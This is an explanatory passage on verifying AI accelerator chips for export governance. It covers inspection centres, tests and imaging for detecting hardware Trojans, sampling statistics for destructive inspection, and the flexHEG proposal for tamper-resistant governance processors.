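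The sanctions also affected the inspectors. Because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, it too was on the Entity List, which blocked or delayed some of the tools and equipment it needed. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a separate company to keep it running. A laboratory for American AI chips would be more exposed, since it would probably use American design software and microscopes to check American products, and the US government could cut off both.

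### Microsoft's and Kaspersky's transparency centres

Companies have also opened inspection sites without a host government to supervise them. Microsoft has let governments read source code for Windows and other products since 2003. It opened its first transparency centre at its headquarters near Seattle in 2014, followed by others abroad. Government engineers can examine the code there under Microsoft's rules, but they cannot remove it from the site. This helps a state understand how a product works or look for a suspected flaw. But Microsoft decides what to show visitors, and no outside body is responsible for following up on what they find.

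The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, which the United States suspected of exposing customers to Russian intelligence, opened a centre in Zurich in 2018. Visitors can do more there than a reading room usually allows. They can inspect updates and virus-detection rules as well as source code, and can have the software rebuilt to compare it with the public release. Kaspersky's staff run the site, and visits are short. American officials remained unpersuaded, largely because the Russian government could put pressure on the company in future, a risk that reading code could not have ruled out even in a permanent laboratory like the one in Banbury.

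### Instruments for inspecting nuclear warheads

Huawei's inspectors worked for one side, but specialists in nuclear disarmament have a harder problem because two rival states must rely on the same instrument. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle warheads and a foreign inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. A radiation detector could settle this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of the weapon's design. The host fears that the instrument will leak those secrets, while the inspector fears that it will give a false result.

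An information barrier addresses the host's fear. The detector takes the full measurement inside a closed box, a small computer compares it with criteria both sides have agreed on, and the box shows only a green or a red light. In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway built such a device to test whether an object contained plutonium with the mix of isotopes found in weapons. Engineers from both countries worked on the design, so neither country had to accept the other's finished product.

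The inspector still needs to know that the light shows the true result. One procedure is to make several identical copies of the device and let the inspector randomly choose one to use on the warhead and another to take home and take apart. The host keeps the copy used on the warhead, because it may have recorded secrets. A host who rigged every copy would risk discovery in the inspector's laboratory, and a host who rigged only one could not ensure that the inspector chose it for the measurement.

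Random choice works only if the inspector would recognise a rigged device after taking it apart, which is doubtful when the device contains a modern processor. In their 2019 paper *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University addressed this problem with a prototype built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The prototype compares low-resolution gamma-ray measurements with a stored template to tell whether two sources match.

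The idea depends partly on the 6502's age, since nobody designing it in 1975 could have foreseen its use in warhead inspections or had a reason to give it a backdoor for that purpose. The processor is also simple, with only a few thousand transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed and mapped its circuits. A cheat could put a new chip in an old package, but its circuits would have to match the original's under a microscope. The rest of the device, including the software and the modern parts connected to the detector, still needs ordinary inspection.

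### What carries over to AI chips

With a governance feature, the importing state is like the host of an inspection, and the exporting state is like the inspector. The importing state fears that the feature will spy on the secret models and data on its chips, while the exporting state fears a false report.

Information barriers carry over best. A feature that checks the size of a training job could examine detailed records inside the chip and release only a yes or no on whether the job exceeds a threshold. If the exporting state could choose a new threshold after each reply, twenty answers would be enough to pick out one value from about a million. The two states should therefore agree in advance on the thresholds and on how often anyone may ask.

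Random selection also works well for mass-produced chips, because an importing state that buys thousands of them can pick its own samples for destruction without telling the maker which ones. Its experts might not be able to recognise an implant in the silicon, however. Unlike a warhead instrument, which works for a short time while both sides watch, a governance feature has to work for years in the owner's data centre. The exporting state cannot learn from a dismantled sample what the owner later did to the other chips.

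A 6502 could not do the job. It runs at about a million clock cycles a second, too slow to sign a reply in the few milliseconds that a timed location check allows, and it has no protection against an owner reading out a secret key. But two states could still apply Kütt and Glaser's reasoning by building a governance processor from an older, simple design that many people had studied before anyone proposed the feature, and making it on an old production line. The loss of speed would matter mainly if the processor had to monitor all the data entering a chip.

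The main reason to keep the governance processor separate is to keep it simple enough to inspect. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, more than 20 million times as many as the 6502. A laboratory the size of the one in Banbury could not examine such a chip completely, but it might be able to examine a small root of trust and the connections through which it controls the rest of the chip. Most of the accelerator would still be unexamined, which may be acceptable to a buyer worried only about the new feature, but not to one who suspects the whole chip.

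AI chips also change quickly. Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year and updates firmware in between. The Banbury centre took nine years to verify eight builds, long enough for an AI chip bought at the start to become obsolete. Designers could keep the same governance processor through several generations, so that inspectors would only have to examine its firmware and its connections to each new chip.

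The Banbury building shows that a company can let foreign inspectors hold its most valuable code if it helps to set the security rules. Nvidia would probably also need its suppliers' consent to show their designs, much as Huawei did, and perhaps an American export licence. Huawei accepted the burden because it wanted to prove to other governments that it was trustworthy. While advanced chips are scarce, a small buyer cannot offer Nvidia a comparable reward. The US government has more influence. If it wants foreign buyers to accept a governance feature, it could require the chipmaker to let their inspectors examine that part of the chip.

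### A shared laboratory for smaller importers

Smaller importing states could pool their money and bargaining power in one laboratory. Ten countries sharing a centre as large as Banbury would need to find about four inspectors each. Sharing would ease recruitment, which was difficult even for Britain. In 2017 three people who had already started work in Banbury failed their security clearance and had to leave. The board also warned repeatedly that few candidates had the necessary skills.

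Sharing makes sense only if the members buy the same product. Chips suit sharing better than Huawei's base stations did, because making a separate set of masks for each country would be very expensive, whereas separate software costs little. The members would still need to insist on common firmware and compare its fingerprints, so that a version made for one country would stand out. They would also have to sample each country's deliveries, since someone could tamper with a single shipment.

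About thirty countries, including India and Malaysia, recognise one another's security testing certificates under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. Since 2014 they have done so only for fairly basic levels of testing, unless the product meets requirements that they wrote together. This suggests that governments will accept a foreign laboratory's findings on routine matters but want their own people involved in more important ones. A shared chip laboratory could involve them by letting each member state send engineers who see the raw results and report directly to their own government.

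The members would also have to agree on how to handle serious flaws. If ten countries use the same chip, a flaw in it is valuable to any of them that wants to attack the other nine. In 2019 Britain used its right to withhold full details of a nationally significant flaw from Huawei while operators assessed and reduced the risk. One government could make that decision quickly, but in a shared laboratory each member's intelligence agency might want to hear about the flaw first, and some might prefer that the maker never heard about it.

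## Whether a finished chip can be shown to contain no implant

Once a firmware build is reproducible, a laboratory can compare the binary with its source in seconds. Circuits are much harder to check because there is no way to compute a hash of a piece of silicon. Inspectors have to test the chip from outside or image its interior. Premise 3 of the argument for openness, that someone can show the delivered chips match the design, depends on how much inspectors can learn this way.

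Nobody can currently prove that a finished modern chip contains no implant of any kind. Testers cannot try every input, and microscopes and X-ray machines can rule out only the changes they can detect. Taking the sharpest images usually destroys the chip, so laboratories usually have to examine samples this way rather than the chips that will run in a data centre.

Inspection is still useful because it can rule out a particular kind of change by an attacker with particular abilities. An employee who can edit one file on its way to the foundry has far fewer options than a foundry whose managers are all involved. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) therefore grades the threat of implants according to which companies in the supply chain collude. A certificate that a chip has no implant means little unless it also states which attacker the inspectors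 assumed.

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study commissioned by Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, stated that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan outside the laboratory. It also found no formal process for assuring that hardware is trustworthy throughout the supply chain. The lack of known cases may mean that attackers prefer software, which is easier to attack, or that few buyers have looked for hardware Trojans.

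### What electrical tests can rule out

Manufacturers test chips by feeding in inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, the report of a 2013 workshop by two American research bodies, pointed out that this checks whether a chip does what its designers intended but leaves open the question "Does it do anything else?" An implant that waits for a rare signal passes the test because the chip behaves as it should until the signal comes.

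Suppose an implant activates when it receives one particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, so a tester who tried a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, nearly a billion times the age of the universe. A million testers working in parallel would still need about ten trillion years. Reading the source design would not reveal a trigger added later.

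Testers can improve their chances of finding an implant by concentrating on rare events inside the processor, where an attacker is likely to hide a trigger. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to processors whose design the buyer cannot see. The team identified 368 internal events in an open processor design and ranked them by how seldom ordinary programs cause them. A language model then wrote about 500 short programs to cause these events. The team ran the programs on two other processors, which it treated as unknown, and they caused more than 80 per cent of the rarest events in both.

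An open design helped to test processors other than itself, which is a useful by-product of openness. But almost a fifth of the rarest events remained untested, and an attacker can make an implant's trigger a particular number unrelated to rare events. The researchers could also watch signals inside simulated processors, whereas the buyer of a real chip sees only its outputs. Even if a test happened to activate an implant, the buyer might not notice a quiet leak of data.

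Another approach is to measure how much power each chip draws while it runs a fixed program, since extra circuits use extra power. The test is quick enough to run on every chip in a delivery. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes it as a step between basic electrical tests, which give "negligible assurance" against sophisticated changes, and detailed imaging, which is too slow and expensive to use on every chip. Most chips would pass automatically, a few would go to a person for review, and fewer still would be imaged.

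Power measurements work best when inspectors can compare each chip against a baseline from chips they know are clean. They can get this baseline by recording the power use of several chips and then dismantling them to confirm that they match the design. If every chip has the same implant, all the measurements will agree, and only the dismantling can reveal it. A few altered cells among millions may also change a chip's power use by less than the normal variation between clean chips.

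### The Bochum experiment

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), the standard test of visual inspection, examined whether inspectors could find small changes in a complete chip by comparing pictures of it with its layout.

The team used four chips that Thorben Moos had designed for his doctorate, each made with a finer process than the last. Processes are named roughly for the size of the smallest features they can produce, such as 28 nanometres. Nobody could add implants to the finished chips, so Moos altered their layout files. He made ten changes to each file, so that the chip appeared to have four extra logic cells and six cells of the wrong type. The inspectors did not know what the changes were or where he had made them.

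A chip's standard cells lie at the bottom, under many layers of wiring. The inspectors therefore milled and etched away the silicon on the back of each chip and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope. They needed 4,225 pictures for the 65-nanometre chip alone. Software stitched the pictures together, lined them up with the layout, and compared each cell with others that had the same label.

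| Process | Cells | Area examined | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* calls this a very good rate for more than 1.5 million cells, though the team's count for the four chips is 3.4 million. An analyst spending a minute on each false alarm could clear them all in about nine hours. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and can hide a whole row of cells on the chip with the smallest features.

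The overall score slightly overstates how well the inspection works. The inspectors missed three changes in total, which were half of the six cell replacements on the 28-nanometre chip. Moos also placed his changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the cells that were hardest to tell apart.

The method would have two limits even if the inspectors found every change visible in the pictures. The pictures show the bottom of the chip, so they could miss a change confined to the wiring above. Puschner and colleagues also assume that the layout contains no implant. If someone inserted one before the layout left the design company, the chip and the layout would match.

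An importing state can close part of that gap. Chip companies already use software to prove that the network of cells does the same job as the source design, and inspectors with both files could repeat the proof. They could then compare the layout with the silicon. This comparison requires the layout, so an outside laboratory would need Nuvoton's help to run the Bochum comparison on its OpenTitan chip.

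### Different cells that look the same

The three misses could have come from poor pictures, which a better microscope would fix, or from cells that looked alike, which it might not. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), a group that included several of the original researchers, reanalysed the published pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out which explanation was right.

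They looked at the vias, small vertical metal connections that show up in the pictures as bright dots. For each type of cell, their software lined up 50 examples and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. It then compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of dots that match. If two cells have 16 dots between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.75.

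Using the old pictures from the 2023 experiment, the new software found all the replaced cells, including the three that the inspectors had missed. At 28 nanometres it also reduced the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91, but at 65 nanometres it produced more than 5,000 because it misidentified bright flaws in the pictures as vias.

However, the reanalysis also found a problem that sharper pictures of the same kind would not solve. Five pairs of cells at 28 nanometres scored exactly 1 despite having different functions. Four of these pairs consisted of an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and a buffer, which passes the signal on unchanged. Swapping one for the other reverses a signal inside the chip without moving any dots. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one identical pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none.

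Average similarity was also higher at 28 nanometres (0.5) than in the other three processes (0.35 to 0.37). Dorschel and colleagues suggest that packing cells more tightly forces their designers to use more regular patterns, and they expect the problem to get worse in newer processes. That is plausible, but they had only one cell library for each process, and another company's 28-nanometre cells might be easier to tell apart.

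To show that such swaps could do serious harm, the researchers produced two complete layouts of Ibex, the open processor core in OpenTitan. They swapped three cells in the 65-nanometre version and two in the 28-nanometre version. In simulation, the processor then gave every program the highest level of privilege. An ordinary program on such a chip could read secret keys or bypass secure boot. The researchers judged that pictures like those from 2023 would not reveal the swaps. Neither would lowRISC's correctness proof, which covers only the source design.

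Nobody manufactured the altered processors, so the researchers inferred what inspectors would see from pictures of the same cells in the original chips. All the pictures came from one collection and were taken from the back of the chips. Other techniques might tell some of the pairs of cells apart. The claim is also weaker at 65 nanometres, where even the most similar cells differed slightly.

The altered Ibex would also fail a simple electrical test, because a tester could run an ordinary program that tries to access protected memory and see the processor wrongly allow it. To avoid this, an attacker would have to add a trigger, which Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge would take many more swaps. A circuit that recognises a 128-bit number needs at least dozens of cells, and imaging could detect any of them. Testing and imaging are therefore more useful together than their separate weaknesses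 suggest, because the smallest changes are hard to combine with a rare trigger.

Chip designers can remove the lookalike cells with little effect on the chip. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types that make up the five lookalike pairs. The resulting 28-nanometre processor was 0.013 per cent larger, and its timing and power use changed by less than 0.05 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but the design would no longer contain an identical-looking cell for it to replace.

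A good condition for a purchase contract would be that the maker leave out lookalike cells, which the importing state could check in the layout's list of cells. The state could identify the lookalikes itself by photographing a sample chip, without waiting for the foundry to disclose its cell library. The manual part of this analysis took two to four hours for each of the four chips.

Other design precautions are less dependable. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to arrange 7-nanometre layouts so that an attacker could not add anything harmful. Three specialists played the attackers, who could still exploit some weaknesses in even the best layouts.

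### Changes to the silicon's chemistry

An attacker inside the foundry may be able to tamper with a chip without swapping any cells. Foundries add traces of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon to control how each transistor conducts. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing only the dopants in a few transistors could alter a circuit's behaviour while leaving every wire and outline unchanged.

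Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, writes that such changes would be invisible to most kinds of inspection, including electron microscopes and the best X-ray methods. This is true of routine images, but in 2014 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal dopant differences if inspectors prepare the chip and set up the instrument for that purpose.

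Dopant changes are therefore detectable, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that capturing uniformly good images of this kind across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. They recommend the technique as an extra inspection where the required assurance justifies the cost. It might also tell some of the lookalike cells apart. A laboratory could reserve it for the circuits that protect a signing key or control whether the chip may run.

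Changing the dopants is also harder for an attacker than swapping cells. A remote intruder can swap cells by tampering with the layout file, and the foundry's normal process will then produce the altered chip without anyone there knowing. Changing the dopants often requires a visible departure from the foundry's usual practice or the involvement of more of its staff. A state can reasonably give dopant changes a low priority if it trusts the foundry but worries about the file transfer, but not if it fears the government of the country where the foundry is located.

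### X-rays and infrared light

X-rays can show the inside of a chip without destroying it. The sharpest X-ray images come from ptychography, in which researchers scan a narrow beam across the sample in overlapping steps and calculate an image from the way the X-rays scatter. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that until recently the method could only resolve details of about 15 nanometres, too coarse for the transistors in modern chips. Researchers then reached 4 nanometres at the Swiss Light Source, according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, and mapped part of a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process.

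The Swiss Light Source is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator the size of a large building, and few such machines exist. The imaging is also slow. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes earlier work that imaged 16-nanometre chips at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. This kind of scan views the chip from a few thousand angles and moves the beam to several hundred positions at each angle, for roughly a million exposures in total.

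The scan that set the 4-nanometre record was much faster than earlier work, at about 14,000 resolution elements a second. If each element is a cube 4 nanometres wide, a slice of chip one millimetre square and a thousandth of a millimetre thick contains about 16 trillion of them. Scanning it at that speed would take around 35 years. Inspectors can use the method to check a few suspicious cells, but not to search a whole chip. Aidukas and Phillips, two of the Swiss researchers, acknowledge that electron microscopes can still show finer detail.

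Huang also points out that the owner has to post the chip to a synchrotron in Switzerland and wait for its return, and that someone could tamper with it or swap it in transit. After the interceptions that Snowden's documents revealed, an importing state would probably send its own courier.

X-ray machines that fit in a laboratory avoid the journey, but most of those that can examine chips only show details down to 300 to 600 nanometres. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) concludes that the chip industry has no great option for quick, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres on its own premises. Chip makers want one because they need to diagnose manufacturing faults within about a day, so inspectors may get better machines without governments having to pay for the development.

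Huang, an independent hardware engineer in Singapore, developed IRIS for people who want to check the chip in the device they use. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent in the near infrared. An ordinary digital camera can detect a little of that light once its infrared-blocking filter is removed. Huang shines an infrared lamp on the back of a chip already mounted on its circuit board and photographs the reflection from the lowest layer of metal. The picture is about a hundred times dimmer than one in visible light, so each exposure takes several seconds.

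Huang's best pictures show details as small as about one micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre. A logic cell in a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so IRIS cannot show which cell is which. But it shows the size and position of memory blocks and other large parts, so it would reveal a sizeable extra circuit.

Huang proposes to catch smaller implants with a self-test built into the chip. The chip would calculate a checksum from a mix of test data and data left over from normal operation. An implant would need its own copy of those data to fake the correct checksum, so the more data the test uses, the more circuitry the implant needs, until it is large enough to show up in infrared. Huang estimates that a few bits of stored data would be enough at 28 nanometres and that finer processes would need more. The estimate is rough, and nobody has yet shown that combining the self-test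 with infrared imaging defeats a determined attacker.

IRIS works best with an open design, as Huang notes, because inspectors then know which features to expect. They could still use it on a closed chip to compare a new delivery with a sample they had already dismantled.

| Method | Finest detail | What happens to the chip | Cost and speed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical tests | No picture | Unharmed | Cheap enough for every chip | Rare triggers |
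| Infrared (IRIS) | About 1,000 nm | Unharmed, stays on its board | Modified camera, seconds per picture | Anything the size of a few cells |
| Laboratory X-rays | Mostly 300–600 nm | Unharmed | Specialist machine | Individual cells |
| Synchrotron X-rays | 4 nm at best | Can survive | Very few sites, tiny areas | Dopants, and most of the chip |
| Electron microscope, from the back | Vias in 28 nm cells | Destroyed | One to two days per mm² or two | Lookalike cells, dopants, upper wiring |

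### From a test chip to an AI accelerator

The Bochum chips are far smaller than the ones that export controls cover. At the rate of the 28-nanometre experiment, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the 814 square millimetres of an Nvidia H100. Ten microscopes, which a rich state could afford, would need about four months. But the H100 is made with a much finer process, so the inspectors would need sharper images, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels.

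Infrared inspection faces the same difficulty. The H100 has about 98 transistors per square micrometre, which is roughly the smallest area that IRIS can show. Someone with a reliable picture for comparison might see a hidden processor with 100,000 transistors, which would cover a patch about 32 micrometres across, but would not see a change to a few cells. Inspectors would also have to remove the chip's cooling equipment first.

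Nobody has published an experiment like the one in Bochum on a leading AI accelerator. The 7-nanometre contest tested layouts rather than fabricated chips, and the Swiss X-ray work covered only a tiny part of a commercial chip. This evidence falls far short of showing that inspectors can verify a whole accelerator.

Inspection is much more feasible for the small part of the chip that carries out a governance feature. At the Bochum rate, one microscope could photograph Caliptra's quarter of a square millimetre in about nine hours. If Caliptra sits inside an accelerator, inspectors still have to deal with the accelerator's fine manufacturing process and trace the wires between Caliptra and the rest of the chip. A separate governance processor made on an older production line, as the work on nuclear warheads suggested, would be the easiest to inspect.

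Some designers of instruments for verifying warheads avoid complex chips altogether. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a measuring device made from separate electronic parts large enough to examine one by one, because inspectors could hardly verify every possible state of an integrated circuit. The paper notes that someone could still substitute a malicious part during manufacture or shipping, and it leaves the certification procedure for later work. A governance processor has to perform modern cryptography, so its designers could not avoid complex chips, but they could leave out everything the job does not require.

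Protecting a processor's secret key can conflict with inspecting the processor, even if it is small and simple. To keep the key from the owner, designers may seal the processor in an enclosure that resists drilling, probing and light, which would also prevent the owner from photographing it with IRIS. Huang designed IRIS for people who hold their own keys and trust no vendor, and remarks that where vendors distrust users, protection against tampering takes priority over inspection. The importing state could examine processors before they are sealed, or destroy a sample of sealed ones to inspect them, but it could not use IRIS to re-examine the processor in its own data centre.

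### How many chips to destroy

Because the most precise methods destroy the chip, inspectors have to judge a delivery by a sample. If a share *p* of the chips contains an implant and the inspectors choose *n* chips at random, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of picking at least one with an implant is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one chip in a thousand has an implant, the chance of picking at least one is 9.5 per cent for a sample of 100, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 3,000.

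Inspectors catch an implant only if they pick an altered chip and notice the change. If *q* is the chance that they notice the change when they examine an altered chip, the chance of catching the implant is 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. In the 2023 experiment, *q* was about one half for replaced cells at 28 nanometres. The table gives the number of chips that inspectors must destroy for a 95 per cent chance of catching an implant.

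| Share of chips altered | Inspectors always notice | Inspectors notice half the time | Inspectors never notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip | 1 | 5 | No sample is enough |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 59 | No sample is enough |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 | No sample is enough |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 | No sample is enough |

The middle column assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of finding the change on each chip. This is reasonable if they miss changes because of dust or a blurred picture, since the dust will be elsewhere on the next chip. It is wrong if the attacker has swapped two cells that look alike, because the swap will be just as hard to see on the next chip. Designers who leave out lookalike cells move this kind of attack from the last column to one of the others, which helps far more than destroying another thousand chips to inspect them.

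Inspectors can estimate *q* by testing themselves. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on the forum of the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, sketches a procedure in which the maker registers each batch and a public random draw decides which chips the laboratory destroys. Someone also adds deliberately altered control chips without telling the laboratory which they are. If the laboratory finds 18 of 20 controls, that is some evidence that it would notice similar changes in the real chips. The controls provide no evidence about kinds of change nobody thought to include.

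The number of chips an attacker alters depends on where in the manufacturing process the attack takes place. An H100 nearly fills the area that a foundry can expose with one mask, so a change to the mask affects every H100 made with it, and examining one chip would be enough if the change is visible. But one mask holds about 200 copies of a 4-square-millimetre governance processor, and an attacker could alter just one of them. Inspectors sampling at random would need to destroy about 600 processors for a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one. If they knew each chip's position on the mask, they would need only about 200, one from each position.

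A handful of targeted chips is much harder to find. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a delivery of 10,000 chips and replaces five. Inspectors who destroyed 100 chips to examine them would have a 5 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. To reach 95 per cent, they would have to destroy about 4,500. Sealed crates, trusted couriers and electrical measurements of every chip would be a better use of the money.

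The value of sampling therefore depends on whether the importing state mainly fears sabotage or espionage. Sampling protects well against mass sabotage, provided the change is visible, because a secret off-switch that could shut down much of a country's computing has to be in a large share of the chips, and a sample of a few dozen would probably include an altered one. It protects poorly against targeted espionage, which requires far fewer chips. A single altered accelerator in the right server might expose part of a valuable model.

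A separate governance processor would also be cheaper to inspect. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, destroying 3,000 accelerators would cost $90 million, not including the cost of imaging them. If a governance processor cost $10, destroying 3,000 of them would cost $30,000. Photographing one square millimetre of each processor would take about 12 years on one microscope, or one year on 12 microscopes. A shared laboratory could do that, but it could not examine 3,000 accelerators in full.

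### Assurance in tiers

A buyer can combine these methods according to their cost. It could run electrical tests on every chip, take infrared photographs of chips with exposed backs before installing them, and destructively inspect a small random sample. It could reserve dopant-sensitive imaging and synchrotron time for the few circuits that matter most. Some designers would rather reduce the need for such inspection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests international oversight of production and duplicate processors from rival blocs.

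*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford review of threats from design through manufacture, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection and recommends several layers of defence, with the strongest assurance for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. It also proposes neutral verification authorities and ways for companies to share data without revealing their secrets.

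Tiers are a sensible way to spend a limited inspection budget, but they are hard to apply to AI chips. The accelerator that trains a country's most valuable models is important enough for the highest tier, but inspectors are less able to examine it than any other chip. A small governance processor can meet that tier's standard much sooner.

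## Governance features designed for states that distrust each other

The most detailed plan for a separate governance processor is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The computer scientist David Dalrymple had the original idea. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, written for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. They argue that rival states might accept limits on AI if a neutral inspector could confirm that everyone was complying, but that the major powers would struggle to find an inspector they all trusted. They propose using a device as the inspector, with a design open to everyone who has to rely on it.

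### How flexHEG works

Each AI chip goes into a sealed enclosure with its memory and a guarantee processor, a small open-source processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the study's technical volume, favours building the guarantee processor into the network card, which already carries the chip's traffic to other servers. A company other than the chip maker could supply the card, so the chip would not have to change.

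From this position the guarantee processor can record how much work went into the data it handles. A single running total could count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If B's processor passed on only the total of 3,000, A's would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each processor pass on a list with a separate count for every chip. After a training run, the processors can reduce these lists to one signed claim, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The regulator sees only this claim, because the processors encrypt the rest.

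The enclosure protects the guarantee processor from the chip's owner. In one version, a fine wire mesh runs through the walls, and battery-powered sensors detect any change in the mesh's electrical properties. If they detect one, the device erases its secret keys and may also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing many tiny fuses inside it. The trigger is separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can set it off remotely. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat without leaving a gap for a probe. In early 2025, only four security products held the top rating under the American standard for such protection. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat even the best enclosures.

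The guarantee processor could also require new firmware at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and block the AI chip if the owner failed to install it. The firmware contains any rules about what the chip may do. The owner alone could set these rules as a public commitment, or the device could require signatures from one government or from a quorum of several. The firmware could also contain no rules and only produce signed claims, which the owner could send or withhold.

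### Dalrymple's conditions

In the February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple set out what a device's owner should be able to rely on. The device must never help an authority covertly spy on the owner or alter the owner's data, whatever later firmware does. Its core functions, including any location check, must work in a data centre with no network link or an inbound-only one. The authority may prevent certain computations, but only under policies it has disclosed, and it must have no secret way to shut a customer down. In return, the owner must be unable to escape those policies, even with a foreign government's help.

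Under this bargain, the owner keeps control of its data and the authority controls what the chip may run. This thoroughly addresses the fear of espionage. It offers much less reassurance to a state that fears a foreign shutdown, because disclosed policies can still be harsh, and Dalrymple wants the authority to be able to change them perhaps every ten minutes in an emergency.

The one-way link is especially valuable to an importing state, which can install it without anyone's permission. A typical one has a light source on the outer side and a light detector on the inner side, so even malicious firmware can't send data back through it. For location checks, Dalrymple suggests satellites that continuously broadcast signed signals, which the chip can use to work out where it is without reporting to anyone. But unless someone carries a signed report out by hand, the exporting state learns nothing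 from this check, which is then useful to that state only if the chip restricts itself when it is in the wrong place. The importing state may therefore have to choose between a feature that reveals information and a feature that can stop its chips.

### Feasibility, money and prototypes

Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could meet Dalrymple's condition about later firmware. The device would need a permanent bottom layer of code that rejected any update containing a "backdoor" or a "kill switch". Someone would have to define those terms precisely enough for a machine to apply them. The permanent layer would also have to be free of mistakes, since nobody could correct it afterwards. Finally, the governments holding the signing keys would have to accept this limit on the updates they could issue.

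Dalrymple's original vision was also more private than Petrie and colleagues now think possible. The device would have enforced every rule by itself, and no authority would have needed to know who owned it or where it was. But the same computation can find a software flaw whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, so some information has to reach people who can judge the user's purpose. Inspectors would also need to check early devices for tampering in person, which requires a register of owners and locations.

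Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version of flexHEG would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Their estimates for three of its four projects total about 40 to 80 person-years. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), three donors expected to give $4.1 million, including $2.7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The largest grant, $1.2 million, was for the engineering company Amodo Design. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered another $2 million to $10 million, but for a wider range of devices. Even if all of that had gone to flexHEG, its total funding would have been near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range.

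The one flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use in detail, which is a start on monitoring but far from a processor that controls what enters and leaves the chip. They wanted flexHEG to be ready for large data centres by 2027. Building it into the AI chips themselves would take longer, roughly four to eight years from when a manufacturer began work to when the new chips replaced the old ones in leading AI development. Petrie and colleagues also hoped that American export rules would create early demand, and pointed to the security requirements in the Biden administration's short-lived rule of January 2025.

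### A published standard with a suspected backdoor

Even if engineers solved these problems and published every file, a buyer might still not trust the design. The files show what the design does, but often not why the designers chose it over the alternatives, and that choice can introduce a deliberate weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST published as a standard in 2006. Many cryptographers suspect that the NSA deliberately weakened it. Encryption keys are generated from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages.

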